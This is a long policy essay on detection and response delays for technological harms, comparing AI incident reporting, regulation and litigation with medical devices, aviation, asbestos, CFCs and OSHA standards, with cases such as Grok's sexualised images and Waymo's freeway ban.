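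The study measures only what happened after the manufacturer heard about a problem, and manufacturers never hear about many problems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about device safety. About 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so both figures are rough. In the United States, manufacturers submit more than 95% of adverse event reports for devices, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

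Even 4.4 million reports do not show how often devices fail. The FDA warns against using them to calculate rates or to compare devices. One device might have more reports than another because it is more dangerous, because more hospitals use it, or because its manufacturer reports problems more conscientiously.

AI-enabled medical devices offer some evidence that software faults come to light sooner. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 such devices against the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same process. Most involved diagnostic or measurement errors. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren,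 Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, after a median of 458 days.

Recalls of AI medical devices came much sooner after launch than withdrawals of drugs launched after 1960, which typically took ten years. One likely reason is that a hospital can check a wrong measurement against another instrument the same day. The comparison is unfair to drugs, though, because a device recall may require only a software correction, and many of the AI devices had not been on the market long enough to show a long delay.

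For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no problem reported in the FDA's database or in safety notices from 18 European countries. The faults in those devices must have been found another way, perhaps through the manufacturer's own tests or a complaint that never became a public report. Unlike a drug company, a software company can easily examine its product without waiting for injuries. But a software company can also correct a fault without telling anyone. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

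### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for passing the warning to pilots at TWA.

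NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA because it has no power to punish them.

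Airline accidents are hard to hide because airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and flight recorders preserve much of the evidence. The board investigates causes but cannot punish anyone, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Reporting near misses shortens detection because they are more common than accidents. Suppose that for every child who receives an overdose because of the dosing app, ten parents notice that the dose looks wrong and don't give it. With a constant million users, there would be 100 overdoses and 1,000 near misses a year. If one parent in 20 reported the near miss, a central office would receive its fifth report after about five weeks, when about ten children would have had an overdose. The poison helpline in the earlier example needed 100 overdoses, which took a year.

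Detecting a harm quickly does not always prevent it from recurring. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and the Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive about the faulty sensor readings nine days later. Airlines kept flying the model, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

AI has few of these arrangements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, notes that nobody has yet introduced AI incident reporting widely. AI companies often store conversations, which are something like a flight recorder, but no accident investigator has a general right to read them. A parent who spots a wrong dose can complain to the company, but the company has no general duty to tell its competitors. An engineer who reports a near miss may also create evidence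 for a lawsuit against her employer.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, is the closest thing AI has to a shared accident record. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018, after seeing companies repeat the same mistakes, and modelled it on how the aviation and nuclear power industries record their failures. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document about an AI system that caused harm or nearly did. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event into one numbered incident.

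The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Incident numbers on its home page had reached 1828 by mid-November. Editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July, or about 41 a month. The FDA received roughly 110,000 device reports a month during the BMJ study period. A device report can concern a single malfunction, while one AI incident can involve thousands of people, but the gap also reflects the difference between a legal duty to report and voluntary submission.

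Counts of AI incidents differ widely between databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

Both projects rely on the press, so they usually miss incidents that no journalist covers. Their records probably have more gaps for countries with fewer reporters, as Our World in Data notes. The editor Daniel Atherton tested this in Kosovo. After seeing reports of fake election videos, he searched the local news and worked backwards. As a result, 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Other countries may have just as many incidents that nobody has looked for.

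*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from a database. The database had begun to collect official responses from developers and the organisations using their systems, but had received very few.

Increases in the number of recorded incidents are therefore hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. More harm could explain this, but so could greater press interest or more work by editors. The OECD's monitor shows AI incidents falling as a share of all AI news.

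#### From incident to entry

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives dates for 144 of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. These dates can be used to estimate how long incidents take to enter the database.

| When the incident happened | Number |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| May to December 2025 | 34 |
| Before May 2025 | 19 |

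The median date was about 24 March, about 12 weeks before the middle of the period. A few cases enter the database much faster. When a driverless bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, the city suspended the service and the case was in the database within five days. At the other extreme, police who allegedly relied on facial recognition wrongfully arrested a woman in Maryland in June 2021, and the case entered the database almost five years later.

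Twelve weeks is not an estimate of detection delay. It is too long for cases that newspapers covered promptly but the editors found later. It also leaves out every harm that nobody has noticed, so it is too short for AI harms in general.

How long a harm goes unreported seems to depend on its type. Eleven of the new incidents involved chatbots and self-harm, violence, delusions or dangerous advice. Their median date was 1 May 2025, a year before the quarter began. For robots, driverless cars and other physical systems, the median date was 1 March 2026. This fits the idea that a crash is easier to notice than a harmful conversation, but the evidence is weak. Atherton deliberately collected older cases in both groups, and he warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

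### Legal deadlines

Some governments now require AI companies to report incidents themselves. The deadlines range from one day to about a month.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |
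| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US federal order on automated driving, as amended in 2025 | Crashes | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for many minor ones |

Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported, has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the sections that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, as Liu notes. Until then, the reporting duty will probably have little effect.

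The state laws cover a narrow set of incidents. California defines a critical safety incident as an event such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury that follows the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The dosing app's overdoses would not qualify, regardless of how many children fell ill. Article 73 is broader in one respect, because a serious incident can include a violation of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

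All of these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident. They can shorten the time between the company's discovery and the government's, but not the time it takes the company to learn of the incident. In the dosing example, where the number of users doubles every six months and correction takes a year, 216 children suffer an overdose. If a faster deadline brought the correction forward by 12 days, the difference between California's deadline and New York's, it would prevent about 13 of those overdoses. Halving the five months that it takes anyone to notice the pattern would prevent about 72.

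If the deadline for reporting a harm starts only when a company learns of it, the company has a reason not to look. A company that never checks whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice may have nothing to report. Liability for negligence gives companies a reason to check, since a court may ask what a careful company would have discovered. Later regulation could require companies to look, for example through audits.

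The crash order works better than the others because a driverless car company usually learns of a serious crash within minutes. The car's sensors record the impact, and the police or a passenger may call. A chatbot company has a record of the conversation but often doesn't know what the user did next.

### Harms that stay invisible

Some harms may never be noticed or reported. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential AI failures look like ordinary operation. They describe failures that are spread across several components and people, build up over time, and weaken the checks that would otherwise catch them. Their perspective paper does not estimate how common such failures are, but its argument helps explain why certain harms are rarely recorded as incidents.

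Bias in decisions can go unnoticed. Suppose that a hiring tool advances 20 of every 100 qualified men but only 16 of every 100 equally qualified women. Of the 84 women it rejects, four would have advanced under the men's rate, but nobody can say which four. Each woman sees only her own rejection, which looks like any other. The pattern is visible only in the combined results, which the employer or the software company holds and may never examine. Only five of the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July concerned employment, pricing or profiling. One was an allegation that the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants.

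Psychological effects that develop slowly have no clear starting point. A person who gradually comes to depend on an AI companion, or whose delusions it reinforces, may struggle to notice the change. Friends may see that the person has become withdrawn but not know about the chatbot. If the outcome is already common, such as depression, a doctor can't tell whether the chatbot caused it in a particular patient, and researchers would need to study very large groups to find out whether chatbots contribute to it. The cases that become public tend to be those in which someone died or committed violence and the family or police then read the conversations. When the harm is less extreme, fewer people have a reason to read them.

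Other errors go unnoticed because the person they harm never sees the output. An AI system that summarises a patient's records might leave out an allergy. The summary reads fluently and nothing is obviously missing, so the doctor has little reason to question it, and the patient sees only the prescription. If the patient has a reaction, the hospital may record it as a reaction to the drug rather than an error in the summary.

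Errors are much easier to detect when somebody has both the means and the motive to check for them, as in legal filings. AI systems sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers sometimes cite them. The opposing lawyer can look up each citation and gains an advantage by exposing a false one, so these errors often surface while the case is ongoing. Rejected applicants and patients have nobody in a similar position checking for errors on their behalf.

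People also check a system less as they come to trust it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Users of a tool that is right 99 times in 100 come to see checking as a waste of time, and may then miss the one error. An organisation can make this worse by keeping a human reviewer but giving her too little time to check the tool's output.

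Wider use of AI can slow the detection of its harms. Suppose a hospital introduces software to read scans while two radiologists continue to read every scan independently. They will soon notice what the software misses. If the hospital then saves money by having radiologists read only the scans the software flags, no one will independently check the others. A missed tumour will come to light only when the patient falls ill, perhaps years later, and by then the software will be reading more scans than ever.

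## How long regulators take to act

For drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median delay between the first reported adverse reaction and withdrawal was three years. In other cases, regulators have taken from less than two weeks to several decades to act, and the longest delays did not involve the technologies that were deployed fastest.

### Asbestos

Manufacturers once used asbestos, a mineral with fire-resistant fibres, in products from boiler insulation to brake linings. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* covers its history, mainly in Britain. The chapter is from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of cases in which governments responded slowly to a hazard.

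In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that he had heard factories now took more trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died.

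Further inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify more action. After doctors published more cases in the 1920s, the government commissioned a study of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the share rose to two thirds among those who had done the work for at least 20 years. Dust rules followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who worked with the finished material, such as insulation workers, who faced greater risks. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968.

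By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain's ban on all forms of asbestos took effect in 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not announce a ban on ongoing uses until March 2024. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* dates the start of that delay to Deane's report.

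The length of the British delay depends on when one starts counting. The first rules came 33 years after Deane's warning but only a year after the study of the 363 workers. Bartrip argues in *Too little too late* that hindsight has dominated histories of the 1931 rules. His argument is reasonable for 1898, because one inspector's observations could not show how common the disease was. It is less convincing for the later delay, because the ban came 35 years after most experts had agreed about mesothelioma.

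By one Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The estimate is best treated as rough because it comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigns on such issues.

Gee and Greenberg attribute much of the delay to the 10 to 40 years that asbestos diseases take to appear. By the time workers fell ill, their factories had usually reduced the dust. Manufacturers could reply that the old conditions had caused the illness, and nobody could prove otherwise until another generation had worked under the new ones. An AI company can give the same reply whenever it has replaced the model that caused a harm. The reply may be correct, but a regulator who always accepts it will never act.

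### Workplace safety standards

Asbestos might be an unusually bad case. A larger sample comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. OSHA took nearly eight years (93 months) on average to develop and issue each one. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years.

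On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal. OSHA has to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to comply and can afford it. Its staff gather much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, usually only where the employer agrees to let them in. To survey a whole industry, they have to design a questionnaire and get White House approval, which takes at least a year. Experts and officials also blamed the delays on shifting priorities and the strict standard that courts apply when employers challenge a rule.

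The full decision delay is longer than 93 months. GAO started counting when OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, which could be years after the first sign of harm. GAO also counted only finished standards, so it left out the one for silica dust, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and had still not issued when GAO reported in 2012.

These figures give little support to Marchant's claim that legal institutions are getting slower. OSHA took an average of 70 months to finish a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. It did finish fewer standards, however, with 24 in the 1980s and 10 in the 2000s.

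Congress or the courts set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took about 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Deadlines probably speed up the process, but they may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine.

Rules issued in a hurry can fail in court. A court struck down the entire 15-month standard, which had updated the legal limits on exposure to chemicals. After OSHA lost two court cases over its early rules on benzene, it took seven years to issue a permanent one.

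OSHA can also issue emergency temporary standards for urgent hazards. The required evidence is so hard to assemble that after 1983 it issued no more of them until 2021, when it issued two over COVID-19. Its much vaguer power to enforce employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards has proved more useful. In 2009 OSHA used it to cite a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, without first spending eight years writing a standard on crowds.

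If AI adoption continued at the past year's pace, every US firm would be using AI within four years, about half the time OSHA takes on average to write a standard.

### Why the ozone layer was a faster case

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. Sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and North American companies had eliminated nearly all of this use by 1978, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Consumers acted before the federal government did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in sprays, and other companies followed.

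Progress then stalled. New scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam offset the reduction from spray cans. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, twenty-six countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. Later amendments required a phase-out.

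The decision delay was therefore at most four years for North American spray cans and 13 for the treaty. Both decisions came long before the worst harm, which scientists in the 1970s did not expect until the middle of the 21st century.

Substitutes explain only part of the difference between CFCs and asbestos, because by the 1970s manufacturers could replace asbestos in most uses too. The two cases also differed in who would profit from the switch. DuPont owned more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that DuPont made little money from its main CFCs, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

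Asbestos producers were also organised, but their cartels worked to keep substitutes off the market. A few dominant producers can speed up regulation if they expect to sell the replacement, and can obstruct it very effectively if they don't. Karpf describes an incentive much like DuPont's in complaining that Anthropic wants the government to require tests the company already carries out. That incentive is a reason to check the details of Anthropic's proposals, but it might also get a law passed sooner.

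The evidence of ozone loss was also easier to see. The ozone hole changed the politics while scientists were still arguing about its cause, partly because a hole is more frightening than a declining trend. In asbestos factories, the most visible evidence was misleading. Workers told Gee about healthy former colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party, but these accounts left out those who had died of asbestos disease.

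Regulators' existing powers mattered mainly as a threat. The EPA had proposed wider restrictions on CFCs in 1980, and by 1986 one of DuPont's managers thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. British asbestos manufacturers had less to fear, because inspectors prosecuted only twice in 37 years.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on national self-interest. The United States expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country did. But influential studies of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change suggested that the United States would lose from the agreement, which it refused to ratify. For AI, this suggests that governments will act sooner against harms to their own citizens than against risks they can reduce only by acting together.

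CFCs were the faster case, but Willi and colleagues calculate that the ozone layer would have thinned less and recovered sooner if the world had begun replacing them in 1975 with technology available at the time. They do not call the delay unreasonable, since the science was uncertain and nobody had a credible estimate of the costs.

### How often do regulators act needlessly?

*Late lessons from early warnings* mostly selects cases in which regulators acted too late, so it does not establish that they should always act sooner. The second volume (European Environment Agency, 2013) acknowledges this and tries to correct for it with a review of false alarms.

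For that review, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as genuine only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu;
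- the 1977 decision to require warnings on the sweetener saccharin;
- US officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs;
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest fell outside the definition for other reasons. For example, the scare over a supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism did not count because governments never restricted the vaccine.

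Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be either real risks or false alarms, roughly 29 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, so about one in eight was a false alarm. The figure of 4 in 88 is not an error rate for precautionary rules, because the 88 cases are a collection of alleged false alarms rather than a random sample of such rules, and the definition does not count unsettled cases as false alarms.

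Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers called many risks real without evidence of harm. He writes that they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If he is right, the share of false alarms is higher. The review does support the more modest conclusion that critics who looked for needless regulation found few clear examples.

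The swine flu campaign is the most useful of the four cases for judging quick decisions. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. By March most of the government's vaccine advisers favoured vaccinating everyone. The programme reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought distribution would then take too long.

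### The EU AI Act

The nearest AI equivalent to an OSHA standard is the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Verfassungsblog noted in 2023 that all three drafts of the Act required companies to manage the risks of such systems, meet data standards and assess the systems before putting them on the market.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
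| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, enters into force |
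| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The AI Act took 39 months to go from a proposal to a law in force, the same as OSHA's average from proposal to final rule. That was quick for a law far broader than any OSHA standard. But companies have another 40 months after that before most of the high-risk duties apply, so just over half of the total wait is implementation delay.

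The original plan allowed two years for implementation. The Commission wanted more time mainly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Legislators passed the postponement in eight months, and it entered into force six days before the original deadline.

These dates show how long people will go without the Act's protection. An employer that bought a biased hiring tool in April 2021 could use it for more than six and a half years before the high-risk duties applied, although discrimination law has applied throughout. The dates do not strictly measure a decision delay, because the Commission was trying to prevent harm, not responding to one particular signal.

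### Grok's sexualised images

The Digital Omnibus also contains a ban that took much less time. It began with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X started asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total may include images of invented people or of adults who had consented, so it is not a count of victims.

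| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | India gives X 72 hours to act, and French ministers refer images to prosecutors |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says it will stop Grok putting real people in revealing clothing, and California opens an investigation |
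| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 27 July | The Digital Omnibus enters into force with a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people |
| 2 December | The ban begins to apply |

Indonesia blocked Grok 12 days after the start of the period the campaign group studied. X announced its main restrictions four days later, before Ofcom or the European Commission had completed an investigation. It is hard to tell whether the blocks, the threat of fines or the bad publicity led X to act. The restrictions were incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

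During the 11 days, Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, acting one day sooner would have prevented more images than most regulators could review in a year. No one can fully undo the harm, because other people may have saved copies.

The EU ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply about 11 months after the images started to spread. This was very fast for new legislation. Legislators could move quickly because they added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which was already before them. X had announced its main restrictions more than ten months before the ban applied, so the ban's value lies in stopping other apps and later versions of Grok from producing such images.

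Ofcom's quick start also depended on legal duties that had taken more than five years to put in place. The British government published its plans for an online safety law in 2019, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the duties to deal with illegal content took effect in March 2025. If Grok had produced these images a year earlier, Ofcom could not yet have enforced those duties.

### Orders under existing powers

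Two American actions in 2026 also required no new legislation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. An executive order in June had called for companies to give the government early access to their models voluntarily, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

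On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

Regulators coped well with Grok but badly with asbestos, even though asbestos use grew over decades. This suggests that the speed of a technology is not the main obstacle to regulating it. Regulators' existing powers may matter more, but legal authority alone cannot explain the difference, because OSHA had the power to issue all 58 of its standards and still took an average of 93 months.

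How quickly regulators act seems to depend mainly on how much they have to prove before an order takes effect. OSHA must gather its evidence first, industry by industry. A government that can block a website, restrict an export or limit a permit can act on much less evidence and defend the decision afterwards. OSHA's use of its own powers fits this pattern. It cites employers under the general duty clause, but since 1983 it has rarely issued emergency standards, which require elaborate proof.

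Regulators can also act faster when one company controls the product, as X controlled Grok's image tools and Anthropic controlled its own models. Asbestos, by contrast, was in millions of buildings, and no official could have removed it with a single order.

These cases are few and skewed towards quick action, because quick orders make news and unused powers usually don't. Lina Khan's remark that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive with AI companies suggests that such unused powers exist. The quick cases also involved conduct that was easy to see, such as public images or cars in a closed lane. None involved a harm like biased hiring, which a regulator would need data to find. The evidence favours the hypothesis for visible harms caused by one identifiable company, but it is of very little use for judging hidden harms.

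### Were the quick orders well judged?

California's order looks reasonable. It covered only the roads where the problem had occurred, and the state can lift it once Waymo fixes the fault. Waymo's good overall record, averaged over 270 million miles, is weak evidence of how its cars behave around road workers at high speed. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the car news site Carscoops.

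The order may still lead to more injuries. Suppose it shifts a million freeway miles a week from Waymo to human drivers. At the crash rates for the areas where Waymo operates, that would mean about three more injury crashes a week. The real number is probably lower, because freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets. But the possible increase is a reason to review the order every few weeks rather than leave it in place for years.

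Blocking Grok was a blunter measure because it also cut off people who used it harmlessly. A government could use the same power against a service that embarrassed it. With hundreds of thousands of images appearing each day, a short block was easier to justify than a long one would have been.

The Commerce Department's order is much harder to assess. The models were restored after 19 days, which could mean that Anthropic had dealt with a real danger or that the danger had never been serious. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, the order could count as a false alarm only if good evidence showed that the risk did not exist. Outsiders cannot show this without the government's evidence, nor can they show that the order prevented harm.

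## How long courts take to settle the law

The US government is relying on the courts to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that officials argue existing liability laws would work better than new rules, but that few precedents establish who pays when an AI system causes harm. Until judges settle that question, companies don't know how careful they have to be, and injured people don't know whether suing is worthwhile.

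### From injury to precedent

Suppose a child suffers permanent liver damage because of the dosing app, and her parents sue the company for negligence in a US federal court. They begin by filing a complaint, which sets out what happened and why the company is liable.

The company will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the parents' account is true and decides whether the law would give them a remedy. Rulings on these motions are often the first opinions judges write about a new technology, so much early case law concerns unproven accusations.

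If the case survives, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. During this stage, called discovery, the parents' lawyers might learn that an engineer had warned about pounds and kilograms. The company can then ask the judge to rule without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If the judge refuses and the two sides don't settle, the case goes to trial.

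A verdict for the parents would make the company pay, but it would not bind other courts. The case would set a binding precedent only if the losing side appealed and the appeals judges published an opinion on the disputed point. Liability for injuries is also mostly governed by state law, which each state's supreme court interprets with final authority.

The US times below cover the year to June 2026 and come from two 2026 U.S. Courts publications, *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* and *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. The Law Gazette reported the English and Welsh times, which cover April to June 2026.

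| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| US federal courts: filing to the end of a civil case, by any route | 6.9 months |
| US federal courts: filing to civil trial | 33.7 months |
| US federal courts: notice of appeal to decision | 5.8 to 15.9 months, depending on the region |
| England and Wales: small claims to trial | 41 weeks |
| England and Wales: larger claims to trial | 55.9 weeks |

The national median for a federal appeal was 9.6 months in the year to June 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2025). A family that waited the median time for both trial and appeal would have a ruling about 3.6 years after filing, though this sum is only a guide because the two medians come from different sets of cases. If the dosing app's user count doubled every six months, the app would have 49 times as many users when the trial opened as when the parents sued. At ChatGPT's recent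 growth rate, it would have 3.7 times as many.

English courts look much faster, but their figure includes many routine claims, such as those over road accidents. Times also vary widely within the United States. The median wait for a civil trial was 66.4 months in Washington, DC, and 16.4 months in southern Florida in 2025 (Tata 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*). Part of this gap reflects different kinds of cases, but it suggests that some courts could move faster.

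The national median has stayed between 28 and 36 months since 2021. Faster deployment could lengthen this procedural delay by producing more lawsuits.

### Cases that end without a precedent

Few civil cases reach trial. In two U.S. federal regions, 257 of the 34,701 civil cases that closed in 2024 ended at trial, or about one in 135, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. In England and Wales, about 3% of County Court cases end at a final hearing, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *County Courts*.

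Most of the rest settle, lapse or end because the defendant never responds. Settling usually makes sense for both sides. Suppose the parents would receive $1 million if they won, and a trial would cost each side $150,000. The parents think they have a 60% chance of winning, while the company thinks the parents have a 40% chance. The parents should accept anything above $450,000, and the company should pay anything up to $550,000.

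If losing would also set a precedent that cost the company $50 million in other cases, the company should be willing to pay up to $20.55 million to avoid a judgment. A settlement would compensate the parents well, but the next family would have to start again without a precedent. A company that settles strong claims and fights weak ones can even build a body of case law in its favour.

Arbitration also leaves no precedent. Many companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision is usually confidential and binds nobody else. William Landes and Richard Posner explained in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) that a private judge has little reason to produce a precedent, because the parties pay for the decision but most of the benefit of a precedent goes to other people.

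Appeals courts can also disagree with one another. The Supreme Court can resolve such splits over federal law, but it decided only 68 argued cases in each of two recent terms (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, 2026). One unresolved split concerns Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Appeals judges disagree about whether it also protects platforms when their algorithms recommend those posts (Hilbert, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, 2026).

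### Does case law improve by itself?

Some economists have argued that bad legal rules tend to disappear even if judges don't try to remove them. George Priest reasoned in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* (1977) that wasteful rules cause more expensive disputes, which people are more likely to take to court. Suppose a wasteful rule comes before judges ten times a year and an efficient one five times, and judges replace the existing rule at random in one case in ten. The wasteful rule would last one year on average and the efficient one two years, so the efficient rule would be in force two thirds of the time.

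This depends on injured people knowing that they have a dispute, which job applicants rejected by biased software often don't.

Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* (1977) argues that how a legal rule changes depends on who has a lasting interest in it. If both sides expect to face the same question again, they will keep litigating a wasteful rule until courts overturn it. If only one side does, the law tends to move in that side's favour. An AI company will face the same question many times, while an injured family will probably face it once.

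Specialised law firms can partly restore the balance. The founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, which is also involved in the suits against OpenAI, represents more than 4,000 clients, according to Hilbert. State attorneys general also have a lasting interest and are harder to buy off with a private settlement.

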